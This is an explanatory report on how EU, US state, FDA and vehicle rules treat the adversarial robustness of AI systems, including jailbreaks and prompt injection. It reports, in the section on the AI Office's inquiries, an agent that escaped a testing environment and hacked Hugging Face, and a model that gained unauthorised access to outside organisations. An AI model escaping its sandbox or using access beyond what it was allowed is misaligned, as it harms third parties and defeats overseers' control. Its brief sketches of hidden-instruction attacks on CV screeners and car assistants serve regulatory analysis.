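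Congress left "reasonable assurance" just as vague in section 524B, but FDA reviewers clarify the phrase somewhat each time they send an application back. Most high-risk AI systems will have no such reviewer. The provider will check its own system against the requirements and sign a declaration, and a national authority may inspect the system later. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who concludes that providers largely certify themselves.

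### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptable thresholds for robustness. A technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted doesn't help much, because it defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no language model can do.

Under one proposal, any robustness claim should state which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if the detector misses few thieves. A children's video filter should exclude some harmless videos if that keeps the harmful ones out. The two products could make the same number of mistakes after the same disturbance, and only one might still be fit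 for use.

The CV tool's ranking of candidates must stay stable under disturbances, which could include typing errors, unusual page layouts and hidden instructions. A model might handle the first two perfectly but obey every hidden instruction, and a provider that had tested only for typing errors could truthfully call it robust.

Defining robustness as stable performance can also exclude jailbreaks. The standards that Tamponi and colleagues cite define performance as how well a system does its intended tasks. A chatbot that gives a clear and accurate poison recipe after a jailbreak still writes as well as it did before. The definition covers this failure only if the provider lists refusing such requests among the intended tasks, so a standard for language models would have to require providers to list it.

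Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for shared terms, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of test methods that providers can add to. The repository would become outdated more slowly than a fixed standard. But providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to decide which tests to accept.

### Why the duties now start in 2027 and 2028

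Article 15 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it a month before that date in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the delay was due to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

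Standards matter because EU product law sets broad goals and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a standard, each provider has to argue that its level of robustness is "appropriate", and each authority has to decide whether it agrees.

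According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the standards before the duties begin, and work on them continues. However, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the next international standard on robustness would be detailed enough for so many different uses, and it covers only neural networks. A provider could have a standard to follow in December 2027 and still not know how strong an attacker to test against.

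The Omnibus also confirms that providers who lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Section 524B treats old medical devices similarly.

This exemption will be especially awkward for language models. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, a provider has a reason to avoid retraining that would make an old system more robust. If it doesn't count, the provider could change nearly all of an old system's behaviour and keep the exemption.

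### A ban that covers some jailbreaks

The Omnibus also added a rule that comes closer than Article 15 to requiring resistance to jailbreaks. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

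An ordinary image generator can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended such use. This happens if the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that people observe or report. According to the recitals, misuse includes getting around the safeguards.

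One successful jailbreak would probably not put a provider in breach of this rule. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The case for a breach would be much stronger if a published jailbreak still worked a month after someone reported it. The recitals also take into account how a provider distributes its system, so regulators would expect less correction from the publisher of an open-weight model than from a company that hosts its own model.

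A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of Article 15.

This ban was easier to draft than a rule on questions about poisons would be, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for the banned images. The recitals allow for red-teaming, but how far this protects a researcher who generates abuse material depends on each country's law.

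### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. If the tests give bad results, the provider has to reduce the risk, but the Act does not set an acceptable attack success rate.

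The tests are also limited to risks that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as large-scale harms, such as those linked to biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A provider could thoroughly test whether a jailbreak gets its model to help with a pathogen, never test whether an email can make its assistant leak a file, and probably still comply with Article 55. This leaves the most common worry about AI agents outside both parts of the Act, because an ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk either.

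The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies may sign it to help show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter lists jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. What counts as sufficient depends on a level of acceptable risk that the company defines beforehand and has to justify. The company then sends a report explaining its decision to release a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office does not have to approve the release.

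A separate security commitment mainly concerns theft of a model's weights. The two are easy to confuse, but a company could protect its weights well and still have a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak.

The code also provides for outside evaluators and sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. A jailbreak that hasn't yet contributed to serious harm would not normally trigger any of these deadlines.

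Signing a code of practice does not settle whether a company has complied. The Omnibus notes that these codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. A company that does not sign can try to comply in another way, but it must convince the AI Office that its method is good enough.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

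The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, a company can be fined just for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers, and US companies are not exempt.

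The AI Office's power to evaluate models could matter most for robustness, since the Office would not have to rely on a provider's own attack success rates. It could hire specialists to run an adaptive attack and compare the result with the provider's figures. But it would normally do so after the model was in use.

The Omnibus extends the AI Office's authority from models to many products built on them. If the same company develops the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is generally the only body that enforces the Act for that product. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to explain its system. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million, and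 the maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be €300 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

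The AI Office is paying closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

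No outsider chose an input to make the agents misbehave, so these incidents are not failures of adversarial robustness in the usual sense. An investigation would test how much the duty to assess and reduce risks requires of a provider, but it might not settle how well a model must resist a jailbreak.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in the laboratory

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts much research. One exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both summer incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act may therefore not cover them.

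The Act's scope helps the companies somewhat. In the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that put AI *systems* on the market or into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only putting them on the market. A model that only its developer's staff have used has arguably never been on the market. A recital adds that a model isn't considered on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

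*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways to read the Act's scope provisions as covering internal use. For example, a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products is using it for more than scientific research. Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

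Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Andrš notes that OpenAI's technical report gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

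The exception for real-world testing may help the Commission less than its name suggests. The agents did reach real systems, but the Act uses "real-world testing" to mean planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment for a model already on sale was inadequate.

For robustness, the dispute mainly affects when the AI Office can see test results. Once a company releases a model with systemic risk, it has to document its adversarial tests, including those it ran before release. But if the exemption is broad, the AI Office may have no right to see a bad result while the company is still deciding whether to release the model. By contrast, FDA reviewers read a medical device's penetration test results before anyone can buy the device.

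### Two security rulebooks next to the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers another way to meet part of Article 15. Under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both laws is deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The provider must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

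The shortcut may be hard to use for a language model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and it counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practical conditions. Without that qualification, the requirement would keep nearly all assistants that read strangers' messages off the market, because prompt injection is their best-known vulnerability. A provider could argue that strict limits on what the assistant may do prevent an attacker from gaining anything valuable. That argument is sensible for a booking assistant but weak for an agent with access to a whole inbox.

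The European standards body ETSI has also published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, developed from a British government code. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, testing before release, issuing security updates and publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which addresses the risk that retraining makes a model easier to attack.

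ETSI's list is closer to the FDA's than anything in the AI Act is. But it sets no minimum level of robustness, and companies don't have to follow it unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. It also isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### California and New York

Congress had enacted no binding AI law by early 2026, as Levy and Perl note, so the main American rules on powerful models come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

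Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

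SB 53 does not require any level of robustness. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition does not cover a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard but hurts nobody.

A developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes. If it commits to running an adaptive attack on its filters before each release, it breaks the law by skipping one. This could make a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also rewards vague promises, because the attorney general can enforce very little against a company that writes only that it "tests safeguards as appropriate."

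New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might have found such a risk in a model whose safeguards against weapons advice failed easily. The state removed that provision when it amended the act to match California's approach, so New York too will require disclosure and incident reports but not robustness.

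### AI inside a medical device or a car

American law can already keep an AI medical device off the market for poor security. Section 524B applies to connected devices whether or not they contain AI. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices explain how they deal with threats specific to AI. The draft lists data poisoning, model evasion (inputs that make a model give a wrong answer), model theft or reconstruction, data leaks, and attacks that introduce bias or make a model's performance drift.

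That list suits software that looks for tumours in scans. It doesn't name prompt injection or jailbreaks, probably because the devices the FDA is used to reviewing are not language models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 authorised AI devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology, and reports that none used generative AI. Most do one narrow task that reviewers can check. Such counts go out of date quickly, but on this evidence the FDA has yet to decide what reasonable assurance means for a device built on a language model.

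A hospital may also use language models to draft doctors' notes or handle appointments. Such software is generally not a medical device, so the hospital can use it without FDA review. An instruction hidden in a patient's message could mislead that software too.

In the EU, many medical devices with AI will be high-risk and will have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act from August 2028, as part of the assessment they already undergo. The Commission may exempt them from some of the Act's duties where device law gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which duties. But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Vehicle law is supposed to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course".

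Until that happens, R155 is the main check on an AI assistant in a car. If the assistant can read text messages and unlock the doors, the carmaker's risk assessment should cover a message with planted instructions, because Annex 5 lists accepting information from an untrusted source as a threat. An approval authority could therefore refuse to approve a car because of this weakness, though no authority would have to check for it before the same assistant was released on a phone.

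### AI law next to device and car law

The table compares the duties for medical devices and cars with those in the AI Act. The duties in the high-risk AI column have not yet taken effect.

| Duty | Medical devices (section 524B) | Cars (R155) | High-risk AI (from 2027–28) | Models with systemic risk (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval check | FDA must authorise the device | Authority audits the company and approves the vehicle type | Usually the provider's own assessment; an outside body for many medical devices | None; the provider notifies the Commission |
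| Threat model | Recommended in FDA guidance | Required, and must cover the threats in Annex 5 | Risk management required; Article 15 names some attacks | Risk assessment and adversarial testing required |
| Patching | Regular cycle, and "as soon as possible" for critical flaws | Response within a "reasonable timeframe" | Monitor the system; correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules | Reduce systemic risks; no patching cycle |
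| Disclosure | Procedure for coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Report to the authority at least once a year | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Component list | Software bill of materials | None; manage risks from suppliers | Technical documentation, but no machine-readable list | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data |
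| Sanction | Refusal, injunctions, criminal penalties | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |

The approval check makes the most difference in practice. A carmaker cannot sell a car until its risk assessment is adequate, whereas a model provider with an inadequate assessment can release the model and wait to see whether the AI Office notices. A fine of 3% is large, but a company will discount it by the chance of being caught, and no provider has yet had to pay one under these rules.

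The laws in the disclosure row differ in what they require companies to disclose. Section 524B requires manufacturers to handle flaws even if nobody has exploited them. The AI Act and the state laws mostly cover incidents, so the duty to report begins after something has gone wrong. Under the AI Act, a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak has no right to a reply from the provider. The Code of Practice offers researchers more protection, since its signatories promise not to sue independent evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain conditions.

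AI law goes further than the device and car rules in making suppliers share information. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. If a customer turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to disclose the system's known failure modes and give the customer access for testing. For example, a recruitment firm that has adapted a general system to score CVs could then ask how often hidden instructions manipulate the system. But the provider can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.
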